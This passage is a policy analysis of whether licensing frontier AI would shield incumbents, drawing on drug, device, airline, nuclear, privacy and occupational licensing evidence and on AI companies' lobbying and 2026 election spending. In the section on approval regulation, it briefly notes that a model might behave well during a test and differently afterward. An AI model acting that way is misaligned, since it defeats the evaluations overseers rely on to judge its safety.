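Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss two objections to a spending threshold. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below it. They argue that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and that with so few frontier companies the split would be obvious. The second is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers who spend far less than the threshold. They have no full answer to this, but if it happened they would still regulate the largest companies and invest heavily in protecting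 critical infrastructure.

A spending threshold can become outdated just as a compute threshold can. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A rule with a $1 billion threshold might well have exempted Anthropic in 2023. But Anthropic's computing costs were growing about fourfold a year, so it would have lost the exemption a year later, while it was still far smaller than Google. Unless lawmakers raise the threshold regularly, the rule will cover more and more challengers with a small fraction of the leaders' resources.

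The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI startups, prefers revenue-based thresholds. Its *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* argues that small teams now build costly models, so training costs don't separate startups from giants. Revenue separates them better, but it is an odd measure of danger, because thieves can steal a dangerous model from a lab with no customers. Revenue can also rise very fast. The firm's *What Counts as an AI Startup* mentions a company with few employees whose sales reached an annual rate of $500 million after about 15 months.

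### The barriers that exist without a license

Even a well-funded newcomer has trouble getting enough computing power. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI estimates that the data center Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $35 billion. A license costing $20 million a year would add less than 0.1% to that cost, and Anthropic's computing bill would exceed the annual license fee in about four and a half hours.

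An entrant doesn't need $35 billion to start. It can rent chips instead of building a data center, and much of Anthropic's spending goes to serving customers, which a new company doesn't have yet. But matching a training run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would still cost between $1.9 billion and $4.1 billion at the prices assumed above. A new lab that needed 100 experienced researchers at $2 million a year each would also spend $200 million a year on them, ten times the assumed cost of the license.

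Supporters of licensing can reply that the market is concentrated anyway. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Licensing did not cause this concentration. Capital requirements are also rising. The computing cluster for the largest training run would cost $200 billion by 2030 in the middle scenario of Epoch AI's 2025 projection.

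High barriers have kept the number of entrants small, but the reply leaves out the companies that did enter. Elon Musk started xAI in 2023, and less than two years later it trained the first model known to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. DeepSeek built highly capable models with far less computation than its American rivals. The five companies that hold most of the chips also rent many of them out, so their share of computing power overstates their control over who can train a model.

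A license like the one in the worked example would hardly have stopped Musk or DeepSeek. Musk could easily have paid the $20 million, and DeepSeek-V3 would have been exempt under every threshold in the table of current laws. The most exposed developers are those with enough money to train a model above a compute threshold but not enough to wait comfortably for permission. A revenue test would exempt most of them until they had customers, but a test based only on compute would exempt none of them.

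### Can a small added cost still decide who enters?

Critics can answer that a cost far smaller than the existing barriers still matters to a company that can barely overcome them. Suppose a new lab needs $1 billion to reach the frontier, and investors give it a 5% chance of becoming worth $21 billion. Their expected return is $1.05 billion, a profit of $50 million. A $20 million license reduces that profit to $30 million, and the investors still fund the lab. A one-month wait costs $83 million, which turns the expected profit into a loss, so they don't. They also don't fund it if there is a one-in-twenty chance that the government refuses the license after the lab has spent the money, because that lowers the expected return by about $52 million.

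If investors put the chance of success at 10%, they expect a profit of $1.1 billion, and none of these costs would stop them. The effect on entry therefore depends on how many possible entrants are close to breaking even, which nobody has measured. In theory, there are usually some, because investors keep funding new labs until the next one no longer looks worthwhile. Labs close to breaking even are the least likely to overtake OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so losing one would harm competition less than losing an entrant as strong as xAI.

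## Evidence from industries that already license products and firms

The United States has never licensed frontier models, so the best evidence on which companies a license would keep out comes from other industries. Some regulators in those industries decided how many companies could compete, some judged whether products were safe, and others set rules for how companies handled data or how long workers had to train.

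### Airlines and aircraft

From 1938, a new American airline needed permission from the Civil Aeronautics Board to fly between states, and the board also controlled fares. An applicant had to show that "public convenience and necessity" required its service, so the board could reject a safe, well-funded airline if it thought the existing ones were enough. Stigler cited the board's record of letting in no new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline). That record lasted 40 years, according to *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an Alpena News column that uses the board as a warning about AI regulation.

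Congress removed most of the Civil Aeronautics Board's powers over airline entry in 1978, and new airlines began flying within a few years. They still needed safety certificates from the FAA, so that requirement alone didn't keep airlines out. This before-and-after comparison is rough because the economy also changed, but it is hard to explain four decades without a new trunk carrier except by the board's control over entry.

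None of the AI proposals would let an agency deny a developer a license on the grounds that the market already has enough developers. The board is therefore poor evidence of what a safety license would do, but it is a good reason to keep that power out of the law.

Aircraft manufacturing, the industry Amodei takes as his model, is closer to frontier AI. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all large passenger jets. But a new jet costs many billions of dollars to develop, and airlines want a supplier that will still sell them parts decades later, so there would probably be few manufacturers even without FAA certification. Researchers can't easily separate the effect of certification from these other causes, because there is no comparable market where airlines may buy uncertified jets.

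Aircraft certification has also made the regulator depend on the manufacturer. Boeing knows more about its planes than the FAA does, and the FAA lets Boeing employees do much of the checking. The FAA relied on them for the 737 MAX. Two of those planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people in total. An AI agency might depend on the leading labs in the same way, and a startup would have few engineers to spare for this work.

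### Nuclear power

Between 2012 and 2018 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed 14 large new reactors in the United States. Their owners finished only two, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, at more than twice the original cost estimate. Two more were under construction in South Carolina when the owners abandoned them in 2017, after the reactors' designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt. Construction never began on the other ten. Natural gas was cheap, demand for electricity was growing slowly, and Vogtle's overruns frightened investors.

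Refused licenses can't explain why companies that had licenses didn't build reactors. But regulation may still have discouraged construction. Reviews took years, builders needed approval for many changes to a licensed design, and the count leaves out any company that never applied because it expected a long review. The requirement to get changes approved may be most relevant to AI, since developers change their models far more often than companies redesign reactors.

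### Drugs: the advantage of being early and familiar

Drug approval offers much better data, because researchers can compare hundreds of applications to the same agency. Zucker and colleagues tested their prediction that regulators treat the first companies in a market better, using FDA records on 1,080 new drugs submitted between 1950 and 2006 and eventually approved. Drugs that entered a market later waited longer. An increase of one standard deviation in the order of entry, measured on a logarithmic scale, added 3.6 months to the expected review.

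This pattern protects incumbents in effect, but it depended heavily on the disease and hardly at all on the company, which counts against the idea that favored companies had captured the agency. The more likely cause is that patients press harder for a first treatment than for a fifth. After the FDA approved the AIDS drug AZT in 1987, political pressure for AIDS drugs fell, and later drugs took longer to approve even though some were arguably better. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) describe this case in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, which also examines why large companies get faster decisions.

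Carpenter and colleagues analyzed 766 drugs that companies submitted between 1979 and 2000, including drugs the FDA had not approved, which most earlier studies left out. The FDA's familiarity with large companies, from having reviewed more of their products, explained 30–55% of their advantage. Familiarity and early entry together explained as much as 70%. The researchers also collected data on companies' lobbying budgets, but found no consistent evidence that political clout helped.

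The FDA can't undo the damage to its reputation from approving a dangerous drug, so, on one view, it takes more time with companies it doesn't know. In theory, a familiar company can keep this advantage even if its safety record is slightly below average.

Neither study is an experiment. Large companies may submit better applications in ways the data don't record, and lobbying budgets measure influence imperfectly. Still, the results support Carpenter's theory of protection without capture, and limits on lobbying wouldn't prevent that kind of favoritism. The early-entry effect may be weaker in AI. New models often do things that older ones can't, so customers who already have a chatbot would still press for approval of new models.

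### Medical devices: the cost of going first

In *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, the economist Stern (2014) found the opposite pattern for high-risk medical devices. She examined 847 devices that companies submitted between 1977 and 2007 and the FDA approved. The first device in a product category spent 34% longer in review than the first follow-on device, a difference of 7.2 months. After the first device, the order of entry made no clear difference. She also confirmed, using data on 693 drugs, that later drugs wait longer.

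A 7.2-month delay could cost a pioneer about 8% of the revenue it expects over the device's lifetime. The pioneer can bear this partly because it then has the market to itself for an average of 3.8 years. A frontier AI developer has no such period to recover the cost of educating its regulator.

Stern found that the first device in a new category waits longer for approval even when the FDA already understands its technology. The FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. From 1997 it put some newer defibrillators into separate categories because of design changes, such as a second electrode. The first device in a new category still had a longer review because the agency had not settled what the application should contain.

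*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the journal version of Stern's research, reports that reviews became meaningfully shorter once the FDA published objective guidelines. An AI agency could therefore help entrants by publishing its test requirements before anyone applies. Creating a new category for every new kind of model would deter the startups most likely to try something different.

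Stern observed only approved devices, so her results don't show how many companies gave up before approval. She also compared companies that chose when to enter, so pioneers may differ from followers in other ways.

In her dissertation, Stern also studied capture by examining how more than 1,500 people voted at 110 meetings of the FDA's expert advisory committees. Members with financial conflicts of interest were 18% more likely to vote for a new medical device, but no more likely to vote for a new drug. Oddly, the extra votes went mostly to competitors of the companies they had ties to. Stern suggests that these members were making approval easier for later products, since the FDA approves a follower faster once it has approved a pioneer. If AI reviewers behaved similarly, industry ties would make the agency too lenient instead of closing the market.

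### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

The best evidence for the critics comes from medical devices that the FDA moved into a lower risk class. A company must usually submit clinical evidence to get a high-risk device approved, but for a moderate-risk device it usually has to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For most low-risk devices, registering the factory is enough. In a survey of 204 mostly early-stage companies, the average cost was $75 million for the high-risk route and $24 million for the moderate-risk route.

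Companies reported those costs themselves and had a reason to exaggerate them. The review *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* notes a similar problem in Europe, where the claim that regulatory delay reduces innovation rested largely on self-reports until 2026.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) avoids this problem by measuring what companies did. Rogers compared device types that the FDA moved to a lower class with similar types that it left alone, before and after each change. The two groups had followed similar trends for years beforehand, so the rule changes probably caused the later difference.

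| Change in the rules | New companies | Patents | Prices of related procedures | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk to moderate-risk rules | Up 600% in FDA records | More than doubled | No clear change | No clear change, but hospitalizations may have risen |
| Moderate-risk to low-risk rules | Up 72% in patent records | Up 62%, not significant in the preferred comparison | Down 32% | Hospitalizations down 61–71% |

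The 600% increase started from a low base. Before the change, one new company entered a typical device type every ten years, and afterward seven did over the same period. But the gains went mainly to the companies that the critics worry about. After the move from high-risk to moderate-risk rules, the companies with the least experience of FDA delays submitted about 850% more devices, while the most experienced companies submitted about 50% more.

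The result shows that strict approval rules can reduce entry, and that inexperienced companies suffer most. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere, because only 12 device types moved from high-risk to moderate-risk rules, and the FDA picked them because it thought lighter rules would be enough. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a response to an earlier version of the study, Fiedler warned that these devices differed greatly from the rest of their class. He also noted that only about 30% of the increase in new devices came from new entrants.

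The most surprising result is that injuries fell after deregulation. Under the moderate-risk rules, a manufacturer could often defend itself in court by pointing out that it had complied with FDA requirements. It lost that defense when its device moved to the lowest class. Rogers found that larger companies, which had more assets to lose in court, improved safety more. When the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, the manufacturers had no such defense to lose, and safety didn't improve.

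Fiedler doubts the injury data. The FDA's database began to include reports from hospitals in 1991, distributors in 1993 and manufacturers in 1996, around the same time as many of the changes in class. Rogers counts the 2015 result as evidence against a reporting problem. But deaths and hospitalizations were rare enough before the changes that a shift in reporting could affect the results a lot.

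If Rogers is right about liability, an AI license would do more harm if it protected its holder from lawsuits. That protection would be worth most to the largest companies and would remove one of their reasons to be careful. Congress could prevent this by stating that a license is no defense in court.

Rogers doesn't recommend lighter rules for every product. He estimates that moving a type of device from high-risk to moderate-risk rules makes it more dangerous until that type is about 30 years old. His estimate for a move from moderate-risk to low-risk rules is 63 years. By then, manufacturers know how the devices fail. His findings on entry support the critics, but frontier models are far younger than these devices, so his findings on age support reviewing new models before release.

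Testing can also help a newcomer sell its product. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2015) compared medical device rules in the European Union and the United States. They found patterns consistent with buyers learning useful information from the stricter American tests, although testing also raises costs and delays entry. A hospital that knows nothing about a small manufacturer may buy from a famous one. A business choosing an AI model might do the same unless someone it trusts has tested the startup's model.

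### Privacy law and the choice of suppliers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforceable since 25 May 2018, doesn't require a license, but it imposed compliance costs and legal risk, including fines of up to 4% of global revenue, on very many companies at once. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied how the GDPR affected the vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor measurement and other services.

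They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites during 2018, using software that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site used. One week after enforcement began, the average site used about 15% fewer vendors. To measure concentration, they used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the vendors' market shares in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

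A monopoly scores 10,000 on the index, and a market with many small companies scores close to zero. The index for all web vendors rose from 146 to 171, or 17%. Google and Facebook account for the rise, since the index fell by 6% when Johnson and colleagues left them out. They also looked at sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival's and then dropped one. The sites kept Google's platform in 98.9% of these cases.

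Websites made these choices, and asking visitors for consent didn't account for them. A website might keep using Google because its service is better or because it seems legally safer. A regulation can help a large supplier by changing what customers do, even if every supplier can afford to comply.

By the end of 2018 the index for all vendors was almost back to its earlier level, though advertising remained 6% more concentrated. This doesn't prove that such effects always fade, because regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry over these practices until the end of 2020, and websites may have learned that they could ignore the law. Johnson and colleagues also had no good comparison group of unaffected websites, so they trusted the sudden drop in the first week more than the recovery.

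In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found a larger effect among 4.1 million phone apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. GDPR led about a third of the apps to leave, and the number of new apps fell by half. Many apps cost little to make and earn little, so a modest compliance cost can easily exceed the expected profit, which is rarely true of a frontier model.

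But frontier AI has few companies, so losing one matters more. If five developers have equal shares, the index is 2,000. If one leaves and the others divide its customers equally, the index rises to 2,500. Most entrants start with a tiny share, so keeping one out would barely change today's index, even if that company would later have become a serious rival.

A license might also reassure customers in a way that the GDPR didn't. Under the GDPR, no official told websites which small vendors were safe to use, but a licensed startup could show customers the same approval that OpenAI had. Until it received its license, though, cautious customers would have another reason to stay with an incumbent.

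### Occupational licenses and hair braiding

Occupational licenses control who may do a job. Blair and Chung (2019), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry Is Occupational Licensing?*, compared workers on either side of state borders where only one state required a license for an occupation. Licensing reduced the number of people in an occupation by an average of 17–27%. People near a border face similar local economies, so this comparison is better evidence that licensing caused the reduction than a comparison of whole states would be.

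The evidence on hair braiding fits Ng's example. In 2012 Mississippi required no training hours and had more than 1,200 registered braiders, while neighboring Louisiana required 500 hours and had 32 licensed ones, according to the Institute for Justice, a law firm that sues on behalf of braiders. Some people in Louisiana surely braided hair without a license, so the gap in working braiders must have been smaller.

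These studies support Ng's general claim that a license can shrink an occupation. They can't be used to predict how many frontier labs a license would deter, and they are more relevant to a license that also covered small companies building on other people's models.

### How far the results carry over

| What the regulator controlled | Evidence | What it can show about cause | How well it fits frontier AI |
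|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | Airlines before and after 1978 | Strong but informal, since entry changed so sharply | Poorly, unless the agency may judge whether the market needs another developer |
| Safety of products | Drug and device review times | Who waits longer, but not always why | Fairly well on familiarity and unclear requirements, less well on the length of delays |
| Safety of products | Devices moved to a lower risk class | A causal effect for the devices the FDA chose | Well on inexperienced companies, poorly on the size of the effect |
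| Safety of products | Reactors with licenses that nobody built | That other obstacles can stop a licensed project | Well, because both industries need huge amounts of capital |
| Handling of data | Web vendors and apps under the GDPR | A sudden change at the deadline, with long-run effects unclear | Well on customers' caution, poorly on cheap apps |
| Workers' training | State borders | A causal effect on workers near borders | Poorly for a lab that spends billions |

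The findings on delay are the hardest to apply to AI. In Stern's sample, the average drug review took 23.5 months, so a 3.6-month disadvantage added about 15% to a normal wait. If AI reviews took a month and latecomers also waited 15% longer, they would lose less than five days, but a full 3.6-month delay would take up more than half of the six months that a new model spends at the frontier in the earlier worked example. Nobody knows which comparison is better, but a deadline for the whole review would limit the delay in either case.

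The evidence on direct costs applies less well to frontier AI, since a $75 million approval could ruin a small device company but not a frontier lab. Because frontier AI has so few companies, the averages from these studies are also weak evidence about whether a new company like xAI or DeepSeek would enter.

### Where approval regulation fits AI poorly

Daniel Carpenter, who worked on several of the drug studies, also co-wrote *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), which argues that approval regulation such as the FDA's works when officials can identify the product and its maker, measure the risk, see the test results and detect anyone who evades the system. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions much better than others.

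A drug is a particular molecule, so results from thousands of patients who take it can be combined. Customers can alter an AI model, however, so officials may approve one version and never see the modified one that people use. The company that modifies the model may also be unable to test it properly because the original developer keeps the necessary information secret. Requiring both companies to get approval would solve part of the problem but bring many small businesses into the licensing system.

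Measuring risk is harder still. Researchers have studied for decades how drugs damage the liver, so they know what to look for and can estimate how often the damage will occur. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the AI catastrophes that researchers have identified, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI tests to the financial stress tests used before the 2008 crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave well during a test and differently afterward.

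Enforcement takes a large staff. More than 60,000 people worked as bank examiners across US government agencies in 2022. Even the FDA struggles to make companies finish the studies it requires after approval. For drugs it approved in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of 85 required studies five years later. Similar duties for AI models could be hard on a startup with one product, which would have to keep testing an old model while it builds the next. But if an agency doesn't enforce these duties, careless companies gain an advantage over careful ones.

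The critics worry about the conditions that frontier AI meets best. Officials can easily identify and watch a few large developers, and those developers can afford staff to deal with a regulator. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may depend partly on an industry having few companies. They don't recommend creating such an industry, but an agency that finds a concentrated market easier to supervise has little reason of its own to make it easier for new companies to enter.

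Approval regulation also gives companies that keep releasing new products a reason to behave well. A drug company earns more from its newest drugs than from its old ones, so it needs the regulator's goodwill for future approvals. AI developers would have the same incentive, though it would be strongest for incumbents that expect to submit many more models. An entrant that might run out of money before its second model has less future business to lose.

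### How it could become workable

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. The United States took decades to build its system for drugs. A 1906 law let the government inspect drugs already on sale and remove them from the market, but most new drugs needed no approval. In the 1930s Congress required review before sale, and in 1962 it required proof that drugs worked. Each step depended on better science as well as on public reaction to a crisis.

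AI regulators could similarly use lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, to learn which dangers occur and which tests predict them. An agency could then base a license on tests that had proved useful, and entrants would know the requirements in advance. Countries could also learn from one another without competing to have the weakest rules. European drug regulation, for example, was once more lenient than American regulation but later moved toward the American standard.

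Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge a weakness in this gradual approach. Drug regulators could learn from disasters because the country survived them, but the worst AI risks might leave no chance to learn. A government that fears those risks may have to license models before it has good tests. Early applicants would then face unclear requirements like those that slowed pioneering device makers.

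## What AI companies have asked governments for

Ng and LeCun say that leading AI companies spread fear to win rules that hold back competitors. The best available evidence on that claim is what those companies have asked governments for since 2023.

A company that wants to use regulation against competitors should support rules that burden its rivals more than itself and oppose those that mainly burden itself. A company that sincerely fears a catastrophe should also support rules that cost it money or slow it down. Many rules fit both motives, since a rule that costs a company money may cost its rivals more. Support for a proposal reveals the most about motive when the proposal exempts entrants, binds only the leaders, or earns its supporters powerful enemies, because a company looking for protection has little reason to support it. A company may also simply want to avoid expense, in which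 case it will oppose almost any binding rule.

### The requests of 2023 and OpenAI's reversal

In May 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft both called for licensing, much as the critics' account predicts, and Microsoft wanted data centers licensed too. The other incumbents didn't join them. In June Google told the Commerce Department that it preferred oversight by existing regulators, with technical guidance from a standards agency, to a new "Department of AI". Meta was giving away model weights and had the most to lose from licensing.

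OpenAI was less enthusiastic about binding rules in Europe, where lawmakers were adding duties for general-purpose models to the AI Act. Eight days after his Senate testimony, Altman said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Time magazine reported in June that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 not to treat models like GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. *AI companies policy advocacy* (2025), a compilation by a critic who wants stronger regulation, says Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied against the same part of the act without opposing it publicly.

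OpenAI told Washington it wanted licenses only for models above a high level of capability, while the duties it resisted in Brussels would have applied to products it was already selling. Although this looks like regulatory capture, a company that believed its current models were safe could consistently hold both positions.

OpenAI's later conduct fits the critics' account less well. The Washington Post reported that in May 2025 Altman told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. By then xAI and DeepSeek had shown that new companies could reach the frontier or come close. A company that wanted licensing to keep out new competitors would have had more reason to ask for it than in 2023, but OpenAI argued against it. OpenAI did want some rules that would bind rivals. Two months earlier, it had urged the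 White House to consider restrictions on Chinese-made models, naming DeepSeek.

### State laws and the attempt to override them

From 2024, the main disputes were over state laws that did not require a license. The companies also argued over federal preemption, meaning a national law that would stop states from enforcing their own AI rules. The table lists their positions up to September 2025, from *AI companies policy advocacy*.

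| Company | California's SB 1047 (2024) | California's SB 53 (2025) | Federal preemption (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Opposed | Supported |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | None listed | Supported, alongside a light federal framework |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a step in the right direction after it passed the legislature | Supported |
| Microsoft | None listed | None listed | Lobbyists acting for it supported |
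| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then neutral | Supported | Opposed |

SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed, would have imposed safety duties on developers of very expensive models. Those developers were mostly the companies in the table, so their opposition is consistent with wanting to avoid a burden. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was then trying to catch up with them, endorsed the bill. Under Ng's account, we would instead expect the leaders to support the bill and xAI to oppose it.

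Anthropic's part in that episode can be interpreted in more than one way. It asked legislators to remove a proposed state agency and most of the penalties that could apply before any harm occurred. A company might make that request to lighten its duties, but would be unlikely to make it if it hoped to capture the agency. Amodei gave his own account on 7 December 2026, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) translates in full. He says he thought a veto was almost certain unless at least one large AI company became neutral, so he spent weeks reading the bill and drafting alternatives. Anthropic then tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition, but failed because they still found the amended bill too strict. He also says that an investor made mafia-style threats against him to make Anthropic oppose the bill outright.

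This is an interested party's account, written to answer safety advocates who accuse Anthropic of weakening bills. The public record supports part of it. Anthropic wrote in its final letter to the governor that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it added that it wasn't certain.

Amodei makes a similar argument about California's SB 53. He says Anthropic drafted a stronger version, which the bill's sponsors had to weaken so that another large company would at least stay neutral. After the law passed, Anthropic promoted stricter bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and he claims an important role in the Illinois law. Because of a revenue test, the strictest duties in the California and Illinois laws apply to Anthropic but not to most new entrants.

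Incumbents can also cite harm to startups when they oppose a rule that applies mainly to themselves. Jack Clark, who led Anthropic's policy work, criticized New York's RAISE Act in 2025 partly because its fines might hurt smaller companies. One of the bill's sponsors replied that he had written it so that it would not cover them.

The dispute over preemption hurt Anthropic more. In May 2025 it was lobbying members of Congress to vote against a bill that would have blocked state AI rules and was a priority for the Trump administration. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that White House staff had come to see the company as an obstacle, while most technology executives were trying to win the administration's favor. That October Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, publicly accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, and the investor and LinkedIn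 co-founder Reid Hoffman defended it (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

Anthropic defended state laws that applied to it, even though doing so led to a quarrel with the government. This is some of the best evidence that its concern is sincere, but it isn't proof. Albergotti suggested that the stance might help Anthropic recruit researchers who would see it as more principled, and might leave it better placed under the next president.

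### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors funded both sides of this argument in the midterm elections. They gave much of the money through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. By late September, AI developers, executives and investors on both sides had together given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

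Leading the Future, the largest network, started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from investors in OpenAI. A rival network, Public First, started months later to oppose it and says it supports tighter regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports, based on federal filings, that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that on one candidate, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had written the RAISE Act and who lost in June.

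Public First's supporters include Amodei, who gave $1 million of his own money. Anthropic gave Public First's associated nonprofit, Public First Action, $20 million in February and promised another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Anthropic required that its money not go toward elections. The nonprofit announced a $15 million campaign to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans, according to Baeza Garcia's *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (2026).

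Spending on the general election was lower. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on it by 26 October and had reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Including the primaries, the two networks spent at least $58 million on elections. Leading the Future also moved over $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says broke disclosure rules.

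The advertisements reveal little about what the donors wanted. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's movement, and another praised a Texas Republican as a warrior for it. The choice of opponents is more informative, because attacking a legislator who wrote safety rules would make little sense if Brockman and OpenAI's investors wanted strict rules that would shut out competitors. They might have wanted a different law that burdened rivals more, but they haven't used the network to campaign for a license.

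Companies can also spend heavily to capture policy and fail. White (2026) reported in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto and AI super PACs together spent $250 million, and that in competitive races most of the money went to losing candidates. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans supported by AI super PACs lost.

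### What policy experts saw from inside

Filings record money but miss most private conversations, so Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews, each 40 to 60 minutes long, with people who follow AI policy closely. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American advocacy groups, think tanks and foundations, and four with European or British policy experts. The interviewer showed interviewees a list of ways industry can influence government and asked which mattered most in AI.

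Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews. It means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider at all, for instance by arguing that regulation would mean losing a race with China. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13. Ten interviewees described influence over academic research, and nine described companies withholding or selecting information. Only four thought donations and gifts were an important channel. Another expected them to become one, as they have with the super PACs of 2026.

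Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted it was happening. One said developers had not yet turned AI into a successful business, so they weren't trying to protect it with regulation. Another said regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. The doubt about commercial success no longer holds, and Anthropic now has a great deal to protect. Its revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Kahn.

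A former congressional staffer described a subtler version of the critics' theory. Large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they spend little to comply while competitors have to spend more to catch up. This could apply to licensing, since the leading labs already run most of the tests a regulator would probably demand.

The study has limits beyond its size. The researchers chose the experts partly for convenience, and the experts could describe companies' motives only as outsiders. Showing them a list may have suggested answers to them. The interviews also took place before the fight over SB 1047 and before any AI super PAC existed.

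Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) took a larger-scale approach in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, studying news articles published around major international AI events. They identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture and found methods similar to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage can document that companies try to influence rules, but it favors conduct that journalists notice. Also, if AI companies use a method that tobacco companies used to avoid regulation, that is little evidence of whether AI companies want more regulation.

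### The quarrel of August 2026

The argument over Anthropic's motives became personal in August 2026 on *All-In*, a podcast co-hosted by Sacks, who had by then left his post as AI czar. The technology investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei expected Anthropic to become, perhaps, "the only private company in the world at some point." Baker took this to mean that Amodei envisioned Anthropic and the US government alone deciding who could use very powerful AI. He also blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI and increasing opposition to data centers. Sacks called the alleged remark "hubristic" and repeated his claim that Anthropic was using fear to win regulation that only it could easily comply with.

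Kahn reported that an Anthropic spokeswoman, Sasha de Marigny, called the story "complete and utter nonsense". On X, Baker thanked someone for "setting the record straight", but said that serious people in Silicon Valley believed some version of it because it fitted Amodei's public messages. Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself had not directly denied the story.

Amodei replied on 15 August with a post about regulation. He rejected the idea that the choice is between concentrating AI in a few hands through regulation and distributing it widely. He argued that fair procedures can themselves spread power, just as courts protect vulnerable people better than a mob does. He said AI tends to concentrate power with or without regulation, because performance improves with more computation. In his view, open-weight models help somewhat but shift power toward whoever owns the most chips.

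He then said that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He offered several examples:

- SB 53 and SB 1047 "completely exempt" companies below a certain revenue or training cost.
- Anthropic has advocated more rigorous federal tests for frontier models than for models behind the frontier.
- It wants any slowdown to apply to the very best models and leave developers free to catch up.

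In July, Amodei and more than 1,200 other employees of leading labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

Sacks replied with his "DMV for AI" remark. He said Amodei thought frontier AI was too powerful to distribute, while he and his allies thought it was too powerful to centralize. On his podcast on 21 August, Sacks attacked proposals, supported by Amodei and Altman, for an AI regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026).

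### How well Amodei's answer holds up

His claim about state law is partly wrong. SB 53 exempts low-revenue companies from its strictest duties, but some duties still apply to those that train a large enough model. SB 1047 did exempt models that were cheap to train, and Amodei says Anthropic objected that the cutoff was too low. But the bill would have covered a startup that had raised enough money for a very expensive training run.

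Anthropic's own framework has a similar gap, because its spending test covers some startups that have no customers yet. Amodei's proposals exempt small companies, but few of those threaten Anthropic. The well-funded challengers that do would face the same duties as Anthropic.

The proposals for stricter frontier tests and for pacing are better evidence for him, because they would bind Anthropic whenever it had one of the best models. Suppose Anthropic's best model scores 100 on some measure of ability, a challenger's scores 80, and the government temporarily forbids models that score above 100. Anthropic would lose its lead and probably some customers as the challenger caught up. But the rule would also protect Anthropic from falling behind, because the challenger would have to stop at 100 too. A company mainly interested in profit would usually prefer to keep its lead, unless it expected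 to lose it soon.

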